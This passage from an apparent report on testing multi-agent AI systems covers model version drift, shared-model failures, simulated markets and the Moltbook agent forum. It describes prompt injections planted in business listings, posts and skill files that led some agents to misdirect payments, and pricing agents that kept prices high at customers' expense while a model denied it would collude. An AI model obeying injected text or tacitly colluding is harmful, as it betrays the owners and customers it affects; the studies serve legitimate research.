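If each of ten components changes every 60 days on average, the configuration lasts an average of 60/10 = 6 days. The probability that it stays unchanged throughout a five-day test is e^(−5/6), or about 43 per cent. A team that restarts the test after every change needs (e^(5/6) − 1) × 6 ≈ 7.8 days on average to complete it. The tested configuration then lasts only another six days on average, because the model assumes that the chance of a change does not depend on the time since the last one.

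| Components | Average life of the configuration | Five-day tests that finish undisturbed | Average time to complete one, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 days | 85% | 5.4 days |
| 5 | 12 days | 66% | 6.2 days |
| 10 | 6 days | 43% | 7.8 days |
| 20 | 3 days | 19% | 12.9 days |
| 50 | 1.2 days | 1.6% | 76 days |

The assumption that each component changes at random times has little effect on the result. If each of the ten components changed exactly every 60 days, on unrelated dates, a five-day test would finish undisturbed with probability (55/60)^10, or 42 per cent. The assumption that the components change independently matters much more. If all ten owners made their changes on the same day every 60 days, the configuration would last 60 days and 92 per cent of five-day tests would finish undisturbed. Agreeing on common release dates could therefore help more than testing faster,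 although independent owners would have to give up some freedom to do it.

The model also counts harmless changes. If only one change in ten affected the property under test, that property would hold for 60 days on average, but the testers would not know beforehand which change would affect it. A configuration can also change when nobody has released anything. *Loosely-Structured Software* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes agents that rewrite their own instruction and skill files while they work.

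The 60 days is only an illustration, but one part of the rate has been measured. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models to other companies' software. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months, asked for a single token (a fragment of text) in reply, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its most likely replies. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each day's averages with the next day's and flagged only jumps far outside the endpoint's usual variation.

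There were 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, which is about one every 14 months. At that rate, a configuration of ten such endpoints would last 42 days on average, and 89 per cent of five-day tests would finish without a change. The method cannot distinguish a new model from a change in the provider's hardware or software, and no provider confirmed a change. But the count leaves out announced new versions and any changes an agent's owner makes to its prompts and tools, so it is better read as a minimum for one component than as a typical rate for a whole agent.

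### Testing the combinations

Old versions also stay in use after new ones appear, so testers may face many configurations at once. Ten components with three live versions each can combine in 3^10 = 59,049 ways. At one minute per combination, testing them all would take 41 days without a break, and by then the list of versions would be out of date.

Engineers can reduce this work with pairwise testing, which relies on the idea that many faults occur when just two particular versions are used together. Ten components form 45 pairs, and with three versions of each component, every pair has nine version combinations, for 405 in all. One test of all ten components covers 45 of these, so at least nine tests are necessary. Known designs cover all 405 in fifteen tests, whereas testing every full configuration would take 59,049.

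Pairwise tests can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular versions run together, and there are 3,240 such combinations. Each of the fifteen tests must be repeated many times, because language models do not always give the same answer. The tester must also be able to run every version. The manufacturer can install three versions of its own software, but it cannot make the supplier keep two old sales agents running for the tests.

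### How much behaviour changes between versions

Interest in this problem grew in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of ChatGPT's models. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite this as an example of a model changing without a new version, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the two versions were explicitly different. The models tested are now far out of date.

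A new model version can score higher on average and still get questions wrong that the old version answered correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call each such case a negative flip. They compared six pairs of old and new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on questions in several subjects, maths problems and programming tasks. On one problem about a teacher's weekly income, the older Qwen model correctly answered $7,425, and its successor answered $2,925. Across the five updates within a single model family, the old models solved between 43 and 125 of the 164 tasks in one programming benchmark, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of the tasks its predecessor had solved. The researchers made the models always choose the most likely next token, so chance differences between runs do not explain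 the losses.

They then looked for a warning sign that could identify the broken answers without anyone checking them. No sign worked best on every task. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while measures of how far the new model had moved from the old one more often added information on harder maths and code. The models they tested were small by current standards, and most of the measures need access to a model's internals, which companies selling access to closed models do not give.

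Commercial models also lose correct answers when they are updated. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 lost 4.8 per cent of previously correct judgements with one prompt, and 11.5 per cent with another that made the model work through a rubric step by step. The researchers suspect that a small shift in one step can change the final judgement. If so, an update may be more likely to disrupt an agent that takes twenty steps than a program that asks a model one question. Returning to the older model also loses correct answers. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent of the older model's correct judgements, but moving back lost 21.8 per cent of the newer model's.

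Model updates can change the format of output as well as its accuracy. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, three to five times each. Functions for database queries and signing in stayed stable, but structured output often changed. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its results in data that nobody had requested. One function passed every test on one day and failed a security test the next, although the model's name was the same. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the model, but with so few runs the difference could also have been chance.

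These studies test one model at a time, whereas *Agents that Matter* (2026) replaced the models of individual agents within a team that worked on a planning task. All the agents originally ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers ranked the agents by how the team performed without each one, then used the ranking to choose whose model to replace. Replacing one agent's model changed the average success rate by only a few points and cut the amount of text the team processed by 14 to 25 per cent, except when the new model was a very small one that took almost no useful actions.

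This is encouraging, but an average can hide negative flips, since a team may start failing some tasks while succeeding at others it used to fail. One group of researchers also controlled the whole team, and the agents were not bargaining against one another. The effect of a replacement on the amount of text was less predictable. In other experiments, with a different pair of models, the replacement increased it.

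Replacing an agent's model is easy partly because the agents exchange ordinary text, which any model can read. Some experimental systems exchange the models' internal numerical states instead, to save time. *LatBridge* (2026) studies how such agents can keep communicating after one of them gets a new model. Text avoids this problem, but it also lets the system keep running when a replacement model interprets a phrase differently.

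### One update for many owners

The calculation of configuration life treated each component as separate, but many firms rent the same few models. Their agents can then suffer a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a dependency. If a hundred firms' agents each use a different model that changes every 60 days, fewer than two agents change on an average day, and the other firms can carry on normally. If all hundred use the same model, they all change at once every 60 days.

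Sharing a model also weakens checks between agents. Suppose that after an update a buyer's agent misreads 5 per cent of offers, and a second agent that reviews its work has the same error rate. If the two run on unrelated models and their errors are independent, both misread the same offer in 0.25 per cent of cases. If they share a model, they may misread the same offers, and the figure can be as high as 5 per cent, twenty times the rate for independent errors.

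A system can lose its tested configuration even when the provider has not released a new model. In three incidents in 2025, users of Grok, the model available on the social network X, received a version with altered standing instructions. Its maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update, as Chauvin and colleagues recount. In the same year, Anthropic reported that three bugs in its own systems had degraded Claude Sonnet 4. Routing errors affected up to 16 per cent of requests at one point, although the interface customers used did not change.

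Sharing a model has advantages too. A configuration with fewer models has fewer parts that can change, so it lasts longer, and when a provider withdraws a bad update, it repairs every agent that uses the model. OpenAI's rollback in 2025 restored the earlier behaviour for all ChatGPT users within about a day. But firms cannot weigh these advantages against the risk unless they know what they share, and under A2A a buyer and a supplier may depend on the same provider without knowing it.

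### Holding a version still

The simplest remedy is to pin the version, which means asking the provider for a particular dated model instead of the latest one. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends this, along with rerunning tests after even minor updates. Pinning lets a firm choose when it moves to a new model, but it depends on the provider keeping the named model the same. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but nine at the 14 endpoints of a smaller provider, Fireworks. Of all 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A firm that needs certainty can run an open-weight model on its own computers, if it can afford to.

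A pinned model also misses improvements, including changes that providers make to stop newly discovered attacks. Providers eventually retire old versions, and on the retirement date every firm still using that version has to move, so pinning can turn scattered changes into one large simultaneous change. Firms that know the date can test the successor first. The manufacturer also cannot pin the supplier's model, so the agent on the other side of a deal can still change.

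It would help there if contracts required each firm to tell the other before changing its agent's model. The two could then assess the change together, as neighbouring air traffic providers must. But a firm may not give notice if it considers the change too small to mention. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models, along with their known limitations.

### Testing and watching for changes

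A firm with advance notice of an update can test the new version before using it. Chishti and colleagues propose that a firm write down what its application needs, group its tests by type of risk and block any version that misses a threshold in any group, even if its average score is higher. For a programming assistant, the thresholds might be a 95 per cent pass rate for database code, perfect formatting and no security violations. These requirements could also set the terms of a conditional guarantee like those for farm machinery. The guarantee would lapse when the model changed and resume once the new version passed the tests.

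The researchers acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and have no measure of how much behaviour their prompts cover. Small test sets also often miss rare faults. If a new model fails on 1 per cent of a certain type of request, 25 independent trials will miss the fault 78 per cent of the time. A firm needs about 300 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. This holds only if the test requests resemble the ones that cause the fault.

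Staged release, in which a provider gives an update to a few users first, limits the harm from problems that the tests miss. It works only if someone measures the right thing. User approval was a poor measure in 2025, when OpenAI's trial users liked the flattering model. OpenAI planned to add an optional early-testing phase for some updates and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. Staged release also keeps two versions in use at once, which increases the number of version combinations that other firms face.

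After release, monitoring has to look for changes in the model's output, because the software reports no errors. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a firm typically takes between 24 hours and several weeks to detect a silent update by the provider. The method of sending a single letter costs about 14 cents per endpoint per year, against $146 or more for the older methods that Chauvin and colleagues compared. However, it needs the model's output probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace provided. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) demonstrates a method on 131 endpoints that needs only the model's text. A firm can use either method to detect a change, but not to judge whether the change matters. The manufacturer can't use either to check the model behind the supplier's agent, because it can send messages only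 to the agent.

A change can also make the monitor useless, because the monitor compares the agent with a record of how the old model behaved. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, discarding the old record and returning the agent to work only after it passes its tests again. If the model changes every 60 days on average and the tests take five days, the agent is available about 92 per cent of the time. If the firm applied the same rule to all ten components of the earlier example, the agent would be available only 43 per cent of the time, which few businesses would accept.

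### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider decided on and documented in advance don't count as substantial.

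The test is based on a change's effects, which suits language models better than a rule based on version numbers would. A new model that leaves compliance intact need not trigger a new assessment, while a small change to a system prompt could. But the firm that built the screening system on a rented model has to notice a change before it can judge the effects. Chauvin and colleagues observe that regulators who assess a system at the start assume that the provider will keep serving the same model. The definition also does not specify how precisely a firm must describe a planned change, so a firm might try to cover future model updates with a general statement.

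Most agents that order bolts or answer customers would probably fall outside the high-risk categories. Even for a high-risk system, the test covers only changes to that system. If a supplier changes its agent and the buyer's agent then starts to behave dangerously, nobody has modified the buyer's system, so neither firm has a reason under the Act's test to assess the two together.

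## Market experiments with agents that serve different principals

A firm can rarely test its agent against the agents of its customers and rivals, because it doesn't control them. Researchers therefore build simulated markets in which they supply every agent and assign each one a principal, the person or company it acts for. They can then compare what each agent did for its principal with the result for the whole market.

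### Customers who take the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built an open-source market in which customers' agents buy from businesses' agents, to find out how close such a market comes to the best possible result for customers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller had 33 customers and 99 businesses. All the customers and businesses were fictional, and the businesses were either Mexican restaurants or contractors.

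Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched a directory, messaged businesses, received priced offers and paid for one. Its instructions were to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. The researchers valued an order that met every requirement at twice the average price of its items, and any other order at nothing. If a meal costs $10 on average, it is worth $20 to the customer, so a customer whose agent pays $8 gains $12. If the agent pays $10 to a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating, the customer loses $10.

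With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did better than both choosing at random among businesses with the right menu and buying from the cheapest one without checking its features. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total.

Customers' total gain fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. The drop was 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, the least affected model, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. The researchers suspect that longer lists lead agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses, whose offers may arrive first.

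The order in which offers arrived strongly affected agents' choices, and they accepted the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast replies, but the effect was smaller in at least one case. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. The order of businesses in the search results hardly affected the leading models.

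The researchers also let businesses put deceptive text in their descriptions, including false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and prompt injections (text written to look like instructions to the model). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable to the strongest injection in the restaurant market, while GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often sent every payment to the deceptive business.

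A restaurant's agent serves its owner well by replying quickly, but a customer's agent that accepts the first reasonable offer fails its owner, who asked for the lowest price. Bansal and colleagues therefore attribute the customers' losses to agents' mistakes, not to conflicting incentives. But these mistakes also change restaurants' incentives. If customers' agents reward speed, restaurants have more reason to buy faster software than to lower their prices. The experiment did not show restaurants doing this, because its businesses did not learn from one sale to the next.

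### High prices without an agreement

Pricing agents can harm customers without making any mistake from their owners' point of view. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would keep prices high without being told to collude. Two agents, each working for a different firm, set the prices of their firms' products for 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. It could keep notes for the next round but could not send messages, and it did not know the demand formula.

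The researchers compared the prices with two benchmarks. The competitive price is the one at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. They used GPT-4 and ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. Both versions told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One added that it should not undermine profitability, and the other added that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more.

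Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions. They were higher with the one that stressed profitability, and the firms' combined profit came close to that of a monopoly. The agents tended to follow each other's price cuts and increases, so a firm gained less from a cut than it would have against a passive competitor.

Some of the agents' notes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars and erased its other notes. The agent's next price rose by about 5 per cent of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. The effect is small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so the wish to avoid them explains only part of the behaviour.

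Both owners got the profit they had asked for, at their customers' expense. An owner who checked only whether the agent followed its instructions would find nothing wrong. Asking the model would not reveal the problem either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not.

### Models from four developers in one market

Competing firms may also rent different models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested markets of four firms whose agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or a DeepSeek model. Lee tested 11 combinations, running each 20 times for 200 rounds per run. The agents again could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention competitors' strategies.

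Lee measured collusion by an index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 when firms earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a monopoly. It can fall below 0 if prices are so low, or so high, that firms earn less than they would under competition. The competitive price in this market was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. These are some of the results for the last 50 rounds:

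| Models running the four firms | Average price | Δ | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
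| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

The result for a market that mixes models can differ widely from the average of those models' separate results. Gemini and DeepSeek averaged 0.48 in their own markets but reached 0.73 together. The four models averaged 0.40 separately but reached only 0.02 in a market with one of each, where customers kept nearly all the benefit of competitive prices.

Lee traces much of this to the models' opening prices and when they stop adjusting them. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude agents rarely changed theirs. A market with two Gemini firms tended to stop at a higher price. GPT agents never stopped adjusting, and prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs that included them, compared with 102 of the 120 without them.

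The firms that kept prices up profited less than the competitors that undercut them. In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini's firms charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek's 1.79. The six-cent difference gave DeepSeek's firms an index of 0.87 and Gemini's 0.59. A Gemini owner could therefore lose sales to a competitor that benefits from Gemini's high price.

In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every firm stayed at the opening price of 3.00. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each firm earned less than half the competitive profit. By Lee's demand formula, any one of them could have earned about 14 times as much by cutting its price to 2.00 while the others stayed at 3.00. Owners and customers both lost in these runs, so the agents failed even at the task their owners had set.

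The evidence that individual mixtures have an effect is weaker than it may appear from the table. Lee tested seven mixtures. After a correction for testing that many, only the market with one of each model differed reliably from the markets it was built from, and only on one of two tests. The mixture of Gemini and GPT looked less collusive than its parts on one day and more collusive on the next, and Lee could not rule out that a provider had changed a model overnight. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026), an earlier experiment in which firms chose quantities instead of prices, also found that pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs running the same model.

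### What tests of single agents miss

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same agents both kinds of test in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They first checked that agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 could find the monopoly price and the competitive price for a single round. The agents came within 5 per cent of the correct answers. Two agents instructed to maximise profit over a long period then set prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level. The first test showed that the agents were competent, but not how they would behave together.

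Lee's figures help explain why competence isn't enough. When all four firms charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 a round. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 in that round, a gain of 0.14. But if the others respond by returning to the competitive price, each firm earns 0.08, which is 0.12 less than at the monopoly price. Two such rounds cancel the gain. An agent that expects this response is right to keep its price high. A test against competitors with fixed prices would leave out the response, and with it the agent's reason for keeping its price high.

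The problem in the Microsoft market could go undetected because of a similar gap in testing. A developer might show the customer's agent three complete offers at once and find that it chooses the cheapest. That test would not show what the agent does when one offer arrives before the other two.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends simulation, then staged tests in which a failure could cause progressively more harm. This advice is meant for a single organisation that controls all its agents. A manufacturer and its supplier could agree to run a joint test, but competing shops are unlikely to. Even with access to all four models, Lee tested only 11 of the 35 markets that four firms choosing among them can form.

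### How much depends on weak models and prompts

Keppo and colleagues give the strongest reasons to doubt that collusion would survive in real markets, because they varied their agents in ways that real firms' agents are also likely to vary.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that aims at short-term profit | 10% |
| One agent with more data about competitors' prices and one with less | 7% |
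| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One larger and one smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |

Differences in patience or data weakened collusion, and five sellers did not sustain it. But Lee's four Claude firms charged about 44 per cent more than the competitive price, so having four sellers does not always prevent collusion. The two experiments used different models and instructions, so neither result gives a general threshold for the number of sellers. A difference in model size had little effect on the final price, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

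Prompt wording clearly affects how high prices go. Fish and colleagues got above-competitive prices with both of their prompts, including when the two firms used different ones. Lee used a shortened version of the prompt that had produced the higher prices, which may have raised the index for some models. Prompts are also an uncertain remedy for collusion. Keppo and colleagues report that agents based on GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. But according to Lee's summary of *Institutional AI*, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) adds that regulators would need to examine the model, its prompt and how the seller deploys it.

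In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the pricing result still holds with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, so it is not peculiar to GPT-4. The drift of Lee's GPT agents looks more like a weakness of a small model. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with minimum reasoning, and the GPT agents' notes contained no profit calculations. A stronger model might well detect that it was charging too much to sell anything.

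In the Microsoft market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the manipulation that fooled several other models, but in some conditions it still accepted the first offer every time. GPT-5's losses with long lists came from a version with minimal reasoning. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the agents that firms would use now. The test is still useful because a firm can repeat it with a current model.

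### Stakes, owners and strangers

The firms in these experiments could not go bankrupt, no customer went hungry and, more importantly, no owner stepped in. The owner of a firm that sold almost nothing at 3.00 would probably cut the price by hand, and the owner of a firm that kept losing sales to a slightly cheaper competitor might change the agent's instructions or model. An owner whose profits had risen would have much less reason to intervene. Real owners might therefore correct pricing that hurts them but not pricing that hurts only their customers.

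Evidence from real markets is limited and mostly concerns older software. Keppo and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues, who found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose only where all local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. This is consistent with the idea that the combination of agents in a market matters, but those algorithms were not language models, and the researchers could not assign them to stations at random.

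The simulated markets were also small and closed. The largest had 400 agents, all supplied by one research team, and no agent joined midway, left or returned under another name. High prices might be harder to sustain among thousands of agents with unknown owners, as the results for five sellers suggest. Such a market would also include more agents built to deceive, and a customer's agent would have no list of them.

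The pricing agents could not talk to one another, but agents connected by A2A can. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Pricing experiments without messaging may therefore understate how much agents would collude if their owners let them exchange messages.

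## Moltbook: an open network of agents with many owners

In the market experiments, one research team supplied every agent and could restart the market. The agents on Moltbook, an online forum that opened on 28 January 2026, came from thousands of people whom no researcher had chosen. The site's rules allow only AI agents to write, though people may watch. Agents post, comment and vote in topic groups called submolts, much as people do on Reddit. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as the largest lasting society of agents open to public view.

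### How an agent joined

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht created the site, but according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, an AI assistant wrote all of its code. Most participants ran OpenClaw, a free agent program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. An owner installs OpenClaw on a computer, connects it to a model such as Claude or GPT, and gives it access to services such as email. A file called SOUL.md sets the agent's personality, and other instruction files, known as skills, explain how to do particular tasks. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and a foundation now looks after the software.

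To join Moltbook, an owner gave the agent a sign-up link. The agent registered and received a key, a secret code that identified it to the site. Moltbook's skill file contained instructions for posting, suggested topics and a minimum wait of four hours between visits. On each visit, an agent read some posts, decided whether to write anything, and then went dormant until the next one.

On 10 March Meta agreed to buy Moltbook and moved the team into its Superintelligence Labs, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported. The companies did not disclose the price. A Meta spokesperson praised the founders' "always-on directory" for connecting agents, according to Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026). The site is still running.

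### Registered agents, active agents and owners

The size of Moltbook depends heavily on what one counts.

| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered agents, early February | About 1.5 million |
| People who owned those agents | About 17,000 |
| Registered agents claimed by the site, June | 2,895,874 |
| "Human-verified" agents claimed by the site, June | 206,839 |
| Agents that had posted or commented by 6 October | 184,909 |

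The last figure comes from De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), who collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. The number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week at the launch, then fell by more than 90 per cent. By October the site received about 10,000 posts but only a few tens of new active agents a day. The researchers put active agents at about 12 per cent of the 1.5 million registered, though the share is closer to 6 per cent of the June total.

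The security company Wiz found the number of owners in the site's database. The average is 88 agents per person, but this is a poor guide to a typical owner, because the site did not limit registrations and anyone could add thousands of agents with a short script. The owners matter more than the agents for assurance. If one person runs 500 accounts, that person can change or stop all of them, so they count as one independently managed part by Maier's test.

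### How much people wrote

Within days, screenshots spread of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and proposing a language that people could not read. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of this the agents had produced without prompting. The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over the first fourteen days.

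Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, since OpenClaw wakes it on a schedule, while a person who tells an agent to post does so at irregular times. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their average. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by people, and could classify only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts. Of these, 15.3 per cent were autonomous, 54.8 per cent were influenced by people, and the rest fell in between.

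The upper threshold is reasonable in that random choice alone would not put an agent in the human group. If an agent wakes on schedule and posts with probability p each time, its coefficient is √(1 − p), which is always below 1. An agent that posts on half its visits scores 0.71. An interruption, however, could put an agent in the human group. Security problems forced the site offline for 44 hours according to Li, although the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour gap and ten times after. If the calculation included the gap, the coefficient would be about 1.5, and a perfectly regular agent would count as influenced by a person.

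The lower threshold has a different weakness. Regular timing shows only that a timer was running, and a person can write a script that posts advertisements every two hours. Li's regular agents posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent following the site's schedule visits every four hours, or six times a day, so many of them were probably not following it.

Li's main check was the restart, when every agent needed a new key. In the first six hours, 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted had irregular timing, which Li attributes to owners who were at their keyboards. Li also found that the share of regular agents rose from 9.2 per cent just before the shutdown to 47.9 per cent in the days after it, and attributes this to such agents needing no manual work to return. These explanations conflict, so the 54.8 per cent figure is a rough indication that people were heavily involved and does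 not measure how many posts they wrote.

The evidence on the most famous posts is better. Li traced six themes to their earliest appearance and found that none began with a clearly regular agent. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people staged the post about a secret language by exploiting the site's weak security. Li also found that four accounts produced 131,399 comments, about 32 per cent of those collected up to 5 February. Nearly all of the four accounts' comments came on a single day, and when several of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. This looks like the work of one script, but the comments varied enough that Li could not rule out several operators.

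Other researchers also have difficulty telling agents from people. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, which suggests automation, but it warns that nobody had verified the accounts as non-human. According to *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026), some agents may share an owner and some posts may come from people imitating agents.

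### Conversations and norms

Moltbook's statistics resemble those of human forums in several ways. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts attracted most of the comments, and that the rate of new comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, as on Twitter. But Moltbook copied Reddit's design, so its ranking of posts may produce some of these patterns whether humans or agents are writing. One difference from Reddit remained in every check the researchers made. A discussion with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook.

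The conversations were also shallow. In discussions with 25 to 99 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically three comments deep, regardless of how many agents took part. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the other returned the comment about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in human networks. Li had only 11.6 per cent of all comments, so some replies were missing. If the collected comments were a random sample, the true rate could be around 9 per cent, still well below the human range. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares Moltbook directly with Reddit, also found that exchanges on Moltbook were mostly one-way and that its communities differed less in subject matter than Reddit's.

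*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) attributes such results to the design of the site. It compares 174,458 Moltbook agents with five human networks, including email at the energy company Enron. Group interactions on Moltbook became rarer and smaller after the launch, which the study attributes to the way the site lets agents interact, without assuming that the agents lack ability.

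Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, did find norms. They followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that the agents responded strongly to votes, adopted the habits of particular communities and enforced those habits on other agents. Adopting a habit is weaker evidence of a norm than correcting an agent that breaks it, because an agent that reads a community's recent posts before writing its own would probably match their style even without a norm.

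At least one common habit among the agents came from the operator. Many agents wrote about "my human", and Li found that Moltbook's skill file included an invitation to share something they had helped their human with. Such references fell from 17.2 per cent of content before the shutdown to 4.4 per cent after it. Someone who saw only the posts could have thought the agents had developed this custom themselves.

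### How instructions spread

Moltbook posts can contain prompt injections, as the business descriptions did in Microsoft's simulated market. An OpenClaw agent that obeys one may have access to its owner's email. Li cites a study by the Simula Research Laboratory that found prompt injections in 2.6 per cent of content. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes campaigns of spam and hidden instructions that people ran through accounts on the site. It also points out that an agent's owner largely decides what it discusses and how, so harmful posts may not reflect what the agent's model would do unprompted.

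*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts urging other agents to act were common, and that the riskier ones were more likely to draw replies enforcing a norm. This is mildly reassuring, but the study had no logs of what agents did after reading the posts. One agent could post a warning while another followed the instruction without replying, and only the second agent's owner would have a record of the action.

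Spreading an instruction from agent to agent seems to be harder than getting one agent to obey it. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes failed attempts to produce text that spread reliably on Moltbook. Li found that replies soon lost the character of the original post. In threads that people had probably started, average length fell from 119 words in the post to 65 in direct replies and 16 in replies to those. Li calls this a forgetting mechanism, but word counts are a poor measure of influence, since a five-word reply can pass on a web link intact. The analysis covered only 267 threads.

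Harm can spread more directly through files that many agents load. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that Moltbook's skill file can change at any time, and a harmful change could reach every agent that rereads the file. Owners also download skills from ClawHub, a public registry for OpenClaw. *After the Party* (2026) counted 33,399 listings at first and 65,175 after 91 days. The number of new listings then fell sharply, but the skills that owners had already installed stayed on their computers.

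### The open database

In Moltbook's first week, security researchers found that anyone could get into its database without signing in. TechRadar reported that the exposed data included 1.5 million agent keys, more than 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. Anyone who took a key could post as that agent, which makes it even less certain who wrote that week's posts.

Only Moltbook's operator could close the gap, and it did so within hours of Wiz reporting it. The operator also took the site offline and reset every key. This was a common-cause failure because the agents of 17,000 owners all depended on one database.

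The agents' owners also had to know, because they needed to reconnect their agents, and only they could change any passwords for other services that their agents had put in private messages. The operator had the owners' addresses, so it was the obvious choice to warn them. Anyone who had trusted a message from an impersonated agent was harder to reach, because nobody had a list of those people.

### Who could see the whole, and who could stop it

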